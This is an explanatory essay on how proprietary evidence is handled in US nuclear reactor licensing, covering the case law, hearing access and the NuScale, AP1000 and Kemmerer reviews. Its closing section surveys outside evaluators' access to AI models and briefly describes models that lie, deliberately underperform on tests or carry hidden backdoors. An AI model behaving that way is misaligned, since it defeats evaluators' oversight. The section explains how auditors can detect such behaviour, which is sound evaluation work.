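According to the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch consulted dictionaries from around 1966, when Congress passed the Act. He found that "confidential" meant private or secret, and that none of the usual sources mentioned substantial competitive harm. The stores kept their figures private and the government had promised to do the same, so the figures were confidential. The Court did not decide whether information would still be confidential without such a promise.

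Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three justices, agreed that the old test demanded too much, but thought an agency should be able to withhold information only if its release would cause "genuine harm" to the owner's economic or business interests. Otherwise, he argued, a business and an agency that both preferred secrecy could keep information from the public. Gorsuch replied that Congress had wanted a workable balance, and that companies may need assurances of secrecy before they cooperate with federal programs.

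Gorsuch's reply about cooperation is weaker for reactor vendors, because a vendor that wants approval has to satisfy the NRC whether or not it likes the agency's secrecy policy. Posner had made much the same point about General Electric. He thought the NRC could rely on its power to demand information and on manufacturers knowing that withholding it would hurt their chances of a license. Gorsuch's reply is stronger for organizations like INPO, which could stop sending reports.

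The NRC relied on *Argus Leader* when it reduced what companies must say about harm in their affidavits.

### One document under both tests

The Reed Report shows how much the result can depend on the test. Under *Critical Mass*, the report would count as required information if the NRC had forced General Electric to supply it, so the company would have to show substantial competitive harm. Posner thought such harm unlikely, since the report was five years old when the NRC decided to release it and some of its criticisms had already come out in Congress. If General Electric had volunteered the report, it would only have had to show that it did not normally publish such studies.

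Under *Argus Leader*, General Electric wouldn't have to prove substantial competitive harm in either case. It had kept the full report private, apart from showing all or part of it to some officials. Requesters could argue that the NRC never assured the company of secrecy, because the agency had expressly reserved the right to disclose what it received in confidence, and Posner doubted General Electric's claim that it had been misled. Requesters could make the same argument about almost any reactor document, since 2.390 still warns companies that withholding is at the Commission's discretion. But *Argus Leader* left open whether an assurance is necessary at all, so a requester could lose even after showing that the NRC gave none.

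| Document | Under *Critical Mass* | Under *Argus Leader* |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Report, if the NRC demanded it | Public, unless General Electric shows substantial competitive harm or the NRC would lose access to similar information | Probably confidential, with room to argue about the NRC's assurance |
| Reed Report, if General Electric volunteered it | Confidential if the company does not normally publish such studies | The same as if the NRC had demanded it |
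| NuScale's fuel test data, which the NRC needed for its review | Confidential if NuScale shows that rivals would save much of the cost of testing | Confidential if NuScale keeps the data private, again with room to argue about the assurance |

A vendor with valuable test data would probably win under either test. The change matters more for documents like the Reed Report, which are private and embarrassing but would not help a competitor much.

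Requesters still have some arguments for disclosure. Since 2016, the Freedom of Information Act has allowed agencies to withhold exempt material only if they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Lower courts have disagreed about what kind of harm counts for commercial information. A requester can also ask the NRC to release a confidential document under the agency's own balancing test, which *Westinghouse* confirmed the NRC may use and *Argus Leader* did not abolish.

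### Reading documents as a party to a hearing

In a licensing hearing, an opponent can gain access to a confidential document without proving that it should be public. Paragraph (b)(6) of 2.390 lets the Commission require that parties have access under a protective order, either before or after it decides whether to withhold the document from everyone else (eCFR). When someone offers the information in evidence, the hearing can continue in a closed session. If the Commission later decides that the information should be public, it also releases the transcript of that session.

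The paragraph preserves "the right, if any" of people directly concerned to inspect a document, but it doesn't create such a right, and the word "may" leaves the decision to the Commission. An opponent usually has to persuade the presiding officer that the document is relevant to an issue in the case. The presiding officer is often a panel of three administrative judges called an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board.

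The protective order states who may read the documents and how they must protect them. Each reader normally signs a non-disclosure agreement promising to follow the order. Typical terms limit the documents to the lawyers and experts working on the case, forbid any other use, and require readers to return or destroy their copies. Lawyers who quote the documents file a complete version for the judges and a public version with the secrets removed. The presiding officer can reprimand or suspend anyone who violates the order. This is a serious threat to a lawyer who regularly appears before the NRC, but an expert who rarely does may worry more about being sued by the vendor.

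These limits let an opponent question a vendor's evidence without giving it to competitors, but they also prevent the opponent from using it anywhere else. Suppose an expert for a local group finds that a vendor's fuel tests stopped 50 degrees below the temperature an accident could reach. The expert can tell the judges, the NRC staff and the vendor, but not the group's own members unless the order covers them. The group could say publicly that the tests are inadequate, without giving proprietary details. Its members and the press would have to trust the group, much as they have to trust the NRC.

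### Getting documents before filing an objection

An opponent has to state specific objections, which the NRC calls contentions, before it can become a party. A contention must identify an issue of law or fact and come with supporting facts or expert opinion, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *National Whistleblower Center v. NRC*. This is difficult when the facts are in a document that only parties can read. Someone who reads the public copy of a fuel report might suspect that the missing numbers would show a problem, but that suspicion is not enough for a contention.

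The NRC tried to solve this with an order that lets a would-be party request documents before filing any contention. Since 2008, it has commonly published this order alongside hearing notices for applications that contain sensitive material. The deadlines below come from the version the NRC used in the 2010s and early 2020s.

| Step | Usual deadline |
|---|---|
| Would-be party requests access | 10 days after the notice |
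| NRC staff decide | 10 days after receiving the request |
| Would-be party challenges a refusal | 5 days after receiving the decision |
| Owner challenges a grant of access | 5 days after the staff announce it |
| New party files contentions based on the documents | 25 days after getting access, or the general deadline if that is later |
| Would-be party files all other contentions | 60 days after the notice |

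The request must identify the application, the interest that the license could harm, and the people who would read the documents. It must also explain why they need the information and why the public version would not be enough to write a contention. The staff then consider whether the need is legitimate and whether the requester is likely to have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. Living near the plant is often enough. If the staff grant access, they can require a non-disclosure agreement or a protective order. An administrative judge hears any challenge to the staff's decision.

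This is better than having no access until the hearing begins, but the requester has to explain why a document matters without having read it. The public copy may give enough clues to do that. For example, someone who wanted NuScale's test results could write that the public copy does not show whether the errors cluster at low pressure, and that an expert needs the individual measurements to find out. The request would be much harder to write if the vendor had removed the whole table and its headings.

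An opponent also has to request evidence from the staff, who are likely to be its adversary in a hearing. The staff have often discussed the application with the company for months, and they usually defend their own findings against the opponent. Appealing to a judge reduces this problem, but the opponent has only five days to write the appeal.

These deadlines may change under the new hearing rules that apply from December 2026, so anyone planning to use the procedure should read the order published with the notice for their hearing.

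### How the Black Fox judges used a secret report

The Reed Report came to the NRC through a 1978 licensing case over Black Fox, a plant planned for Oklahoma with General Electric boiling water reactors. An opponent who had already joined the case wanted to use the report to cross-examine the company's witnesses. The licensing board subpoenaed the report from General Electric, which asked the board to cancel the subpoena.

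Before the board ruled, the two sides settled. General Electric agreed to give excerpts to the lawyers in the case and their technical consultants, under a protective order. It gave the whole report to the board in confidence so the board could check the excerpts for accuracy. The board then used the report to write questions that participants in the case asked witnesses in closed hearings.

This arrangement got the report into the case much faster than the Freedom of Information Act requests got it to the public. Posner was still deciding the lawsuit over those requests in 1984. But General Electric chose the excerpts, and the opponent's experts could not check what it had left out. They had to rely on the judges to notice any omission, though possibly only a specialist in boiling water reactors would recognize it. The board would have had a better check if it had let one of the opponent's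 consultants read the complete report under the same protective order.

The opponent was also lucky to know that the report existed, since General Electric had not published it. People can't request a document, or explain why they need it, without knowing about it. A redacted public copy would at least have made the report's existence known.

The applicant withdrew its application in 1983, so the case ended without a decision on whether to license the plant. It never showed how much the secret evidence would have affected the result, or how the board would have explained that result to people who could not read the report.

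### Complaints about redaction, cost and deadlines

Public Citizen also compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections* reports that the group concluded the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, and accused the agency of shielding the industry's self-criticism from public scrutiny. Public Citizen opposes nuclear power, and the absence of an issue from a public assessment doesn't prove that the NRC ignored it. But outsiders need both sets of reports to make this comparison, and the NRC would not release INPO's.

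The industry replies that plant employees would be less candid if their comments became public, and that plants would then learn less from one another's mistakes. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the comments and the names of the people who made them, but a less convincing one for withholding a plain description of a faulty valve, which the NRC could publish in its own notice without mentioning INPO.

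In the Bailly case, the government argued that its staff had reviewed each company claim for redaction in license applications and concluded that the companies customarily kept the information secret and had a rational basis for doing so. Only a few pages in every thousand had deletions, and the judge remarked on how little the advisory committee had removed. But whether a safety calculation works can depend on a single missing number, and critics can't tell from the page count whether the deleted parts were the important ones.

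Opponents bear most of the cost. A requester who wins a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act can ask the court to make the government pay the legal fees, but has to pay them up front. Congress has barred the NRC from paying opponents' expenses in licensing hearings. A group that gets access to a fuel report gains little if it can't afford an expert to interpret it, and many fuel experts work for vendors, utilities or national laboratories. The NRC and the industry can fairly answer that taxpayers and applicants shouldn't have to finance every objection.

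Opponents have also complained about short deadlines but failed to persuade the courts. The National Whistleblower Center wanted to take part in the license renewal of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland but missed the deadline for filing its contentions. It challenged the NRC's strict policy on extensions. The federal appeals court in Washington issued a judgment in November 1999, withdrew it, reheard the case in March 2000 and ruled against the Center. The NRC wanted to keep renewal cases from dragging on, and applicants have a legitimate interest in learning the objections early.

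Short deadlines are harder to defend when the evidence is secret, because a member of the public can often start reading an application before the hearing notice appears but can't start on the proprietary pages. The NRC took 22 months to review NuScale's fuel equations, while a new party would typically have had 25 days with such a report. The two periods aren't entirely comparable, since the staff had to check the whole method and an opponent needs only one well-supported objection, but 25 days is still little time for an expert to understand a test program, analyse the measurements and write a defensible criticism. The NRC could count the time from the day the expert receives usable data files, and allow longer for large sets of measurements, without delaying objections that rest on public documents.

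Access may also come too late for a legal objection. Opponents of a plant with a certified design might obtain the test data and find a mistake, but they would normally have had to object during the certification, perhaps years before anyone proposed a plant near them.

### The House bills on hearings and Energy Department reactors

On 11 November 2026, the House of Representatives passed by voice vote two bills that bear on these routes. Keith reports that the Efficient Nuclear Licensing Hearings Act, H.R. 5549, would end mandatory hearings on certain license applications when no affected party requests one. The Department of Energy Nuclear Transparency Act, H.R. 9084, would require more public disclosure of certain Energy Department authorizations for nuclear facilities.

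H.R. 5549 would still let people affected by a plant ask for a hearing, so it would take less from opponents than its title might suggest. When nobody asks for one, there is no opposing party to receive documents under a protective order. The hearing then consists mainly of commissioners or judges asking the staff and the applicant whether the review was adequate. Supporters can reasonably say that this repeats the staff's work and delays the license.

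The hearing does have some value, because people who did not carry out the review question the staff on the record and can read the proprietary evidence themselves. Without it, the public would lose that questioning on applications where nobody else checks the staff's work in a hearing. When the NRC loosened the rules for these hearings in April 2026, it removed two provisions listing environmental findings that the presiding officer had to make. It had dropped similar provisions from another part of its regulations in 2007 because it had decided that such detailed instructions were unnecessary.

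The bill could also make the early deadlines more important, because missing one could mean there is no hearing at all, even on a construction permit. If nobody requests a hearing, it might then be because nobody objected, or only because nobody could prepare an objection in time.

H.R. 9084 deals with a different gap, which arises when a company relies on an earlier Energy Department authorization under the NRC's new rule. An opponent may need to know what the department examined and why it was satisfied. But the NRC's secrecy regulation does not govern the department's files, and a party to an NRC hearing can't count on a protective order to obtain documents that the NRC never received.

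More disclosure by the Energy Department would help people write contentions, because they could see which questions the earlier review had covered. It would not necessarily give them the vendor's measurements, since Exemption 4 also applies to the department's records. The bill also covers only that department, so a reactor authorized by the Defense Department could remain harder to examine. If the NRC relied on either department's conclusions without obtaining the underlying test data, an opponent might be unable to get that data through the hearing, even if they knew exactly what to ask for.

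## Three reactor reviews in which proprietary evidence mattered

NRC staff and ACRS members can read test results and calculations that opponents of a license rarely get in time. Committee letters, staff dissents and replies to information requests describe in fair detail how the staff and members used that access in three reviews.

### Diluted boron in NuScale's reactor

NuScale's design groups up to 12 small reactors in one plant, each inside its own steel containment vessel. The water that cools each core contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps limit the chain reaction. In some accidents, emergency valves open and let steam escape into the containment, where it condenses and flows back into the reactor. Boron mostly stays behind when water boils, so the returning water contains very little of it. This water collects in the downcomer, the outer passage that carries coolant down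 before it enters the core from below.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the downcomer holds 10 tonnes of water with 1,000 parts of boron per million. If boron-free water replaces 8 tonnes of it, the average falls to 200 parts per million. If this water surged into the core, the chain reaction could speed up sharply. The danger depends on how much steam condenses, how well the water mixes and how quickly it moves. An outsider could recognize the problem from a public description of the plant, but would need the vendor's dimensions, tests and calculations to judge how serious it was.

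The ACRS reviewed the design partly in closed session from 2018. Members still examined individual chapters of the application, but the ACRS also chose several subjects that cut across the whole plant for deeper review, including boron dilution, the steam generators and the emergency cooling valves.

After committee meetings drew attention to the diluted water in the downcomer, NuScale wrote an internal report on the problem, dated 27 February 2020. The company acknowledged that it had not properly followed up its earlier exercise to identify and rank the physical processes that matter in an accident. NRC staff read the report in an audit. The NRC later described it in its answer to a formal objection from within the staff, but the public copy of that answer omits part of the company's explanation.

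NuScale then changed its emergency cooling system. Lu (2020), in *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events*, wrote that the company did so to address the committee's comments. Lu, an NRC engineer, was preparing an objection to the staff's approval of the changes. According to the objection that the NRC answered, NuScale had overlooked other ways diluted water could reach the core, such as operators injecting water after the emergency valves had opened, or the water sloshing back and forth at low pressure.

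The committee also told the staff that it could not reach a final conclusion on the design's safety until they resolved the boron problem to its satisfaction. In the July reply, *NuScale Area of Focus*, Nieh (2020) wrote only that the staff acknowledged this viewpoint. Nieh headed the NRC's office for reactor regulation at the time and has since become the agency's chairman.

On 29 July the committee recommended certifying the design, but in its *Report by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* it asked to review three unfinished matters later: the emergency valves' performance, the updated calculation of accident probabilities, and a strategy for recovering from boron dilution. The recovery strategy matters because operators who add water after an accident could push the diluted water into the core. World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that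 Margaret Doane, the agency's senior staff official, replied on 25 August that the staff acknowledged the request.

Some concern about the problem remained within the committee. In October, March-Leuba, who chaired the subcommittee on accident analysis, sent the chairman a memo, *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module* (March-Leuba, 2020), with his own recommendations for evaluating how much these events could add to the risk. The full committee cited the memo when it wrote to Doane again on 4 November (ACRS, 2020).

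The ACRS appears to deserve much of the credit for the design change. Two NRC documents connect NuScale's actions to the committee's meetings, and Lu had no obvious reason to exaggerate the committee's part. A committee member may not have been the first to notice the problem, since NuScale or the staff may have discussed it earlier, but the committee seems to have made the company deal with it.

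The public could read the committee's letters, including its refusal to reach a conclusion, but not NuScale's full account of how it missed the problem. Lu marked his entire report as proprietary and export-controlled, although a copy is now on the NRC's website.

### NuScale's steam generators

In most pressurized water reactors, hot water from the reactor flows inside the steam generator's tubes and boils the water around them. In NuScale's design, water boils inside coiled tubes while hot reactor water flows around the outside. Boiling inside a long tube can make the flow unstable. Extra water entering a tube changes how much steam forms and how much the mixture resists flow. The flow then adjusts, but the change takes time to travel along the tube, so the adjustment can overshoot and start another surge. These surges, called density wave oscillations, could wear or fatigue the tubes,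 which separate the radioactive reactor water from the steam that drives the turbine.

ACRS's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), a letter dated 24 March, concluded that the steam generators' design and performance had "not yet been sufficiently validated" and identified accelerated tube wear as a potential concern. NuScale had put a flow restrictor at the inlet of each tube to make oscillations less likely, and it proposed that the company applying to build a plant should develop the method for analysing any remaining instability.

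The committee is harder to credit with finding this problem, because the NRC's reply to its letter shows that the staff had proposed leaving the steam generators out of the settled part of the certification before the committee wrote. The letter did give the public a plain statement that the evidence was insufficient, without revealing any of the company's figures.

The certification left three matters unresolved:

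- the design of a shield wall
- possible leakage from the containment through the system that monitors combustible gas
- the structural strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes

A later applicant must settle these matters, and opponents can still dispute them. According to CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, the certification rule uses the July 2020 edition of NuScale's application. The recovery strategy for diluted boron was not one of the three exclusions, even though the committee had asked to review it later.

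Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* counts the unresolved issues as an inefficiency. That is a fair commercial complaint, but an open exclusion is safer than a certification that treats an unproven component as settled.

When NuScale was preparing another application in 2022, the NRC still listed the analysis of density wave oscillations among the topics on which it had significant observations (NRC, 2022). It prepared a proprietary report of those observations and a public version.

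### A brittle wall in the AP1000

The AP1000's shield building is a tall cylinder around the reactor's containment. It protects the plant from earthquakes and objects thrown by tornadoes, and it supports a tank holding 6.7 million pounds (about 3,000 tonnes) of cooling water. Much of its wall is concrete between two steel plates, which are joined by steel tie bars. The NRC had never reviewed such extensive use of this construction in a structure so important to safety.

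The staff raised concerns in a letter of 15 October 2009. Westinghouse responded by redesigning the roof, strengthening the connections, thickening the steel plates and adding tie bars. By 2010 the remaining dispute was about one of the two kinds of wall section:

| | Module 1 | Module 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the steel-and-concrete wall | About 40% | About 60% |
| Distance between tie bars | About one-sixth of the wall's thickness | About half of the wall's thickness |
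| Where Westinghouse used it | Near connections and other areas of high load | Areas where it expected lower loads |
| Result when tested for shear across the wall | Bent without breaking suddenly | Broke suddenly before the test was complete |

Shear across the wall is the kind of force that an object creates when it strikes from outside. Engineers wanted to know how far the wall could bend under this force after its steel began to give way, which they measured with a ratio:

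ductility ratio = displacement at failure ÷ displacement when the steel starts to yield

Westinghouse and the NRC had agreed that the modules should reach a ratio of 3.0. A wall whose steel began to yield at a displacement of 10 millimetres would have to hold until 30 millimetres. Module 2 fell short, but Westinghouse kept it in the design and the NRC staff accepted it.

John Ma, the staff's lead reviewer for the building, refused to sign the safety evaluation. In *Dissenting View on the AP1000 Shield Building Safety Evaluation Report*, Ma (2010) argued that Westinghouse should either use Module 1 throughout or replace Module 2 with a design that met the agreed limit. Two of the NRC's consultants made the same recommendation. Ma thought calculations of the forces in such an irregular building were approximate at best, so the wall needed to survive even if they were wrong. He compared the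 effect of an impact on Module 2 to the shattering of a glass cup.

Ma's colleagues replied that the forces on Module 2 would stay well below its strength, even in the strongest earthquake the plant had to withstand. Westinghouse's calculations for loads about three times as large suggested that Module 1 would yield first and limit the force on the rest of the wall. The staff also argued that the concrete code Ma relied on was not legally binding and did not require ductility in every part of a structure.

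### Was the dissent right?

The two sides disagreed mainly about how far to trust a calculation. Ma had some good evidence. Specialists at Brookhaven National Laboratory reviewed Westinghouse's computer analysis for the NRC in May 2010 and reported "no confidence" that the company had applied appropriate quality checks. They found that one set of calculations gave some stresses less than a fifth as high as the standard method did, and asked Westinghouse to explain the difference. British nuclear inspectors reviewing the same reactor also questioned the agreement between the tests and the computer results. Even the staff acknowledged in their response that Westinghouse's models did not capture the sudden shear failure seen in the test. The company had limited the strain in the models so that its calculations would stop before that point.

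But Brookhaven reviewed an earlier version of the case, and Westinghouse submitted more material afterwards. The staff also found a weakness in Ma's comparison between Module 2 and ordinary reinforced concrete. The reinforced concrete specimen had more steel to resist shear and was under compression, both of which made it stronger. After adjusting for these differences, the staff calculated that the two specimens would have had about the same strength.

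The consultants' advice was less clear than either side suggested. Frank Vecchio, an expert on reinforced concrete, wrote that the code implicitly called for a ductile failure whatever the expected loads, but acknowledged that the relevant chapter dealt mainly with frames, not shells like the shield building. The staff cited two consultants who had found no requirement for ductility in the code, but did not name them in their response, so it is unclear whether they were the same two who opposed Module 2.

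Thomas Bergman, the NRC manager responsible for the evaluation, sided with the staff. He wrote that Ma's preferred changes would make the building more robust but were not necessary to meet the regulations. He credited Ma and other staff with improving the original design and left the dissent on the record.

Ma seems to have had a strong argument for extra caution, though the public record doesn't establish that the wall was unsafe. A reader would need the withheld strength and margin figures to judge how much error the calculations could tolerate.

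### What the public could read about the test

The ACRS subcommittee discussed the shield building on 17 November 2010, mostly in private. The agenda, ACRS's *Meeting of the Subcommittee on the Westinghouse AP1000 DCD* (2010), gave Westinghouse 25 minutes in open session and 75 in closed session. The NRC dated the public copy of Ma's dissent 3 December, 11 days after Westinghouse asked the agency to withhold the proprietary parts. By then the full committee was in the middle of its three-day meeting on the design, according to the opening of ACRS's *Report on the Final Safety Evaluation Report* (2010).

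According to NucNet's *NRC Committee Gives Approval for Westinghouse AP1000*, the committee endorsed the design subject to further reviews of aircraft crashes and long-term cooling, and to changes that Westinghouse had already agreed to make.

The page counts show the extent of the redactions. The full copy's counts come from NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request* (2011), and the public copy's come from its own page numbers, excluding cover sheets.

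| Part of the file | Pages in full copy | Pages in public copy |
|---|---|---|
| Dissent form and managers' decision | 6 | 6 |
| Ma's dissent and attachments | 34 | 28 |
| Staff response | 21 | 17 |
| Ma's rebuttal and attachments | 23 | 13 |
| Total | 84 | 64 |

About 20 pages are therefore missing, and several of the remaining pages are almost blank. The public could read that the Module 2 specimen had failed suddenly and what ratio it should have reached, but not what ratio it actually reached, how its strength compared with that of ordinary concrete, or much of the consultants' advice.

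Some redactions did little to protect the information. The NRC removed Ma's calculated tie-bar spacing from his dissent but left the figure, 8.1 inches, in the staff's quotation of the same passage. It also removed the safety margin for shear along the wall but left in the stress limit of 680 pounds per square inch and the calculated maximum of 600. Readers could use those figures to calculate a margin of about 12% or 13%, depending on which one they divided by. These mistakes suggest that the redaction was hurried, or that nobody compared the documents.

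Opponents of the reactor wanted the complete file. NC WARN (2011), a North Carolina group, said Congressman Ed Markey had called for the file's release in March 2011. In June, Friends of the Earth requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and asked the NRC to reconsider its earlier secrecy decision (Friends of the Earth, 2011). The NRC refused in July, withholding all 84 pages under Exemption 4 and pointing to the redacted copy.

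People who wanted to comment on the certification could also request access to proprietary documents under special procedures, as the NRC (2011) had invited them to do in February.

### More questions about the shield building

After the dispute over Module 2, the NRC found further technical issues with the shield building and with the peak pressure inside the containment, according to World Nuclear News' *AP1000 concerns for NRC*. By then it had already proposed to certify the amended design. NRC inspectors visited Westinghouse in May and June 2011, asked for more calculations on the building and reviewed the results in August.

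Westinghouse ran more tests and provided more detail, and the design documents reached a nineteenth revision before final approval (ANS). Susan Sterrett, an academic at Carnegie Mellon University, joined one NRC meeting on that revision by telephone. Her attendance shows that an outside expert could follow part of the discussion, but it is not evidence that she found the problems.

In October 2011 the inspectors reported no aircraft-impact findings that required the staff to change their evaluation (NRC). The final rule, NRC's *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011), followed on 30 December. In this case the NRC's own staff found the main problems, and the outside specialists who supported Ma were working for the agency.

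Ma dissented again a decade later, over the earthquake resistance of NuScale's reactor building. *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse in an Earthquake*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that he called the design "likely unsafe" and that the NRC dismissed his objection in April 2021 after a panel and managers reviewed it. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and agreed with Ma.

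### Kemmerer and the committee's narrower review

TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor will use liquid sodium as its coolant and produce 336 megawatts of electricity in steady operation. The application was only for a construction permit, before the design was final, so unanswered questions are more normal than in a design certification.

The ACRS held subcommittee meetings on five days in October 2025, finished its review at a full meeting on 5 and 6 November, and supported the permit. Its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025), dated 16 November, explains that members examined selected parts of the staff's evaluation and concentrated on what they considered unique, new or noteworthy.

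The committee members' references include non-public versions of TerraPower's research plans and its report on layers of protection. The NRC staff also sent them non-public drafts of three chapters of the safety evaluation. These drafts still needed management review and a final legal review, so the committee could raise questions before the staff settled their conclusions, but the text could also change after members had read it.

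The committee identified several weaknesses in the case for the plant:

- Sodium burns in air, and TerraPower still had to provide more detail on how such fires would develop and how the plant would limit them.
- The heat exchanger between the sodium and a molten-salt system was one of the least mature parts of the plant.
- Long air passages for emergency cooling could become blocked.
- The application did not discuss the uncertainty in some complex safety calculations, or the margin left after allowing for it.
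- A device to prevent operators or faults from withdrawing several control rods at once did not have a safety classification.

Members also questioned how TerraPower treated extremely unlikely accidents. The method it used sets no dose limit for accidents expected less often than about once in two million years, but companies must still look for cases in which a small change would make the consequences much worse. The committee found the application unclear on this point. TerraPower said it would examine any accident expected at least once in ten million years, and any accident, however unlikely, that could produce an extremely high dose at the site boundary. It had not yet found one with a dose that high.

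Earlier sodium reactor designs had allowed for an accident in which the core rearranges itself and releases a burst of energy. TerraPower intends to show that such an accident is not credible, and plans to rely on a set of barriers with higher permitted leak rates than earlier containments. The committee thought the company could probably justify this when it applies for the operating license, but did not treat the question as settled.

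These findings are useful, and the public could read all of them because the committee published its full letter. The contribution of the proprietary evidence is much less clear. Most of the concerns are about missing analysis, which members could have noticed in the public application, and the letter doesn't connect any of them to a particular proprietary test or calculation. It also doesn't separate members' own questions from work that TerraPower or the staff had already planned. For example, TerraPower already intended to reconsider the safety classification of the control-rod device, and the committee agreed that it should.

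The review caused little visible delay. The staff finished their evaluation in November, a month ahead of an already accelerated schedule, according to Nuclear News' *NRC completes safety review for TerraPower's Kemmerer project* (2025). The Commission authorized the permit on 4 March 2026 (NRC, 2026). The committee did not ask for a formal reply to its letter, so the operating-license review will be the main way to tell whether TerraPower and the staff acted on it.

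The narrower approach still covered the most important safety functions: controlling the reaction, removing heat and containing radioactive material. No one can know whether members would have found anything in the parts they left out.

### How much the three reviews can prove

The outside committee seems to have caused a change in only one of these designs.

| Problem | Who raised it | Result |
|---|---|---|
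| NuScale's diluted boron | ACRS pressed the issue; a staff engineer objected to the solution | NuScale changed the emergency cooling system |
| NuScale's steam generators | Unclear; the staff, NuScale and ACRS all discussed it | The certification left it unresolved |
| Early weaknesses in the AP1000's shield building | NRC staff | Westinghouse strengthened the design |
| The AP1000's Module 2 | NRC's lead reviewer, supported by its consultants | NRC managers accepted the module |
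| Kemmerer's open safety questions | ACRS listed them; unclear who noticed each one first | TerraPower must address them for the operating license |

The boron case is good evidence that experts with access to confidential material can get a vendor to correct a problem, although they might have managed this without a closed session, and the staff might have caught the problem anyway. In the AP1000 case, engineers who had read the same test results reached opposite conclusions, so access does not guarantee agreement.

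None of this gives a rate at which closed review misses faults. To calculate one, somebody would need to know how many faults the designs contained, including those that nobody found. Statisticians can sometimes estimate such a total from two separate searches:

estimated total = (found by first group × found by second group) ÷ found by both

Suppose the staff found 20 faults, the committee found 10, and 5 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 40, of which the two groups would have found 25 and missed 15. But the method works only if the groups search independently, and ACRS members read the staff's draft evaluation and question its authors. That makes them likely to notice many of the same faults, which would make the estimate too low. The NRC's public files also don't contain complete lists to compare, because a letter or safety evaluation can leave out concerns that reviewers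 dropped during the review.

The choice of cases creates a further bias. These three reviews left useful documents because somebody objected, asked for changes or wrote down what remained to be done. If the staff, the committee and the vendor had all missed a fault, no letter or dissent would have mentioned it.

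## What access outside reviewers of AI models have now

ACRS members see a vendor's test data because the law requires them to review the design, but an outside reviewer of an AI model usually sees only what the developer agrees to show. These reviewers, often called evaluators, include government institutes, nonprofits and companies. Most work only from the model's answers to their prompts, though by late 2026 a few also had desks at developers' offices and could read some internal records.

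### From black-box to white-box

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prompt passes through many layers of calculation, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The last layer gives every possible next token a score, and the system turns these scores into probabilities and picks a token. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sorts access into three levels by how much of this process a reviewer can reach.

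With black-box access, the reviewer sends prompts and reads the output. The developer can make these tests more informative by showing the reasoning the model writes before its answer, switching off the filters that block dangerous requests, or supplying a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. A reviewer who tests only the public product faces both the filters and the refusal training, and may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to use it. That reviewer also has to wait until the model is released.

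Black-box tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If a reviewer draws prompts at random from some collection and none produces a dangerous answer, a common rule of thumb gives the highest rate of dangerous answers still plausible at 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of prompts

If a model gives 3,000 harmless answers and no harmful ones, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is about one in 1,000. That limit applies only to prompts from the same collection, though, and an attacker will look for unusual ones.

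Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as token probabilities. Suppose a dangerous answer is four tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of one in ten. The chance of the whole answer is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. A black-box reviewer would need about 10,000 attempts to expect to see it once, while a grey-box reviewer could calculate the chance from the token probabilities. Grey-box reviewers may also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed, so it gives a better estimate of the worst the model could do if somebody tampered with it.

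With white-box access, reviewers can read and change the model's activations, see how small internal changes would affect the output, and train the model towards goals they choose. They can look for a pattern in the activations that appears when the model lies or deliberately does badly on a test, then alter the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. A reviewer with only black-box access can't easily tell whether a poor test score reflects weakness or deliberate underperformance.

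"White-box access" has no settled meaning. Charnock and colleagues include access through an interface in the term, with the weights kept on the developer's servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines it as full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. A company could therefore promise white-box access and mean only an interface, while the reviewer expects all of these materials.

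Even grey-box access can reveal trade secrets. Suppose a model turns an internal list of 8,000 numbers into scores for 100,000 possible tokens. The lists of scores can vary in only 8,000 independent ways, however many prompts a reviewer tries. With the full scores from enough prompts, the reviewer can count those ways and learn the size of the internal list, a design detail the developer may not want rivals to know.

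### Does deeper access find more?

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much an auditor gains from seeing further into a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how many layers each auditor could read, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results differed across three tasks:

- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access.
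- To detect whether a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, the auditor needed the first hidden layer it could reach, and further layers added little.

Deeper access did not always help the auditor detect kinds of lies that were absent from its training, but using a larger auditor still helped.

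The experiments on fairness and false reporting used small classifiers, and another auditing method might make better use of the same access. But the results are a good reason to ask what a reviewer intends to find out before deciding how much access to grant. For some tasks, greater access may help a lot. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective that a team limited to queries missed.

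The paper also argues that a company refusing deeper access could sometimes offer more queries or computing power instead. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades. They point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, may be very hard to find from outside, even with the complete training data. A reviewer could make millions of queries without trying the right input.

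### Limits on information and time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish information about a model from access to the model. A reviewer may need to know about the training data, how the company deploys the model, and the company's own test results and safeguards. For example, a company's hidden instructions to a chatbot can show whether the chatbot refused a question because of a rule or because it didn't know the answer.

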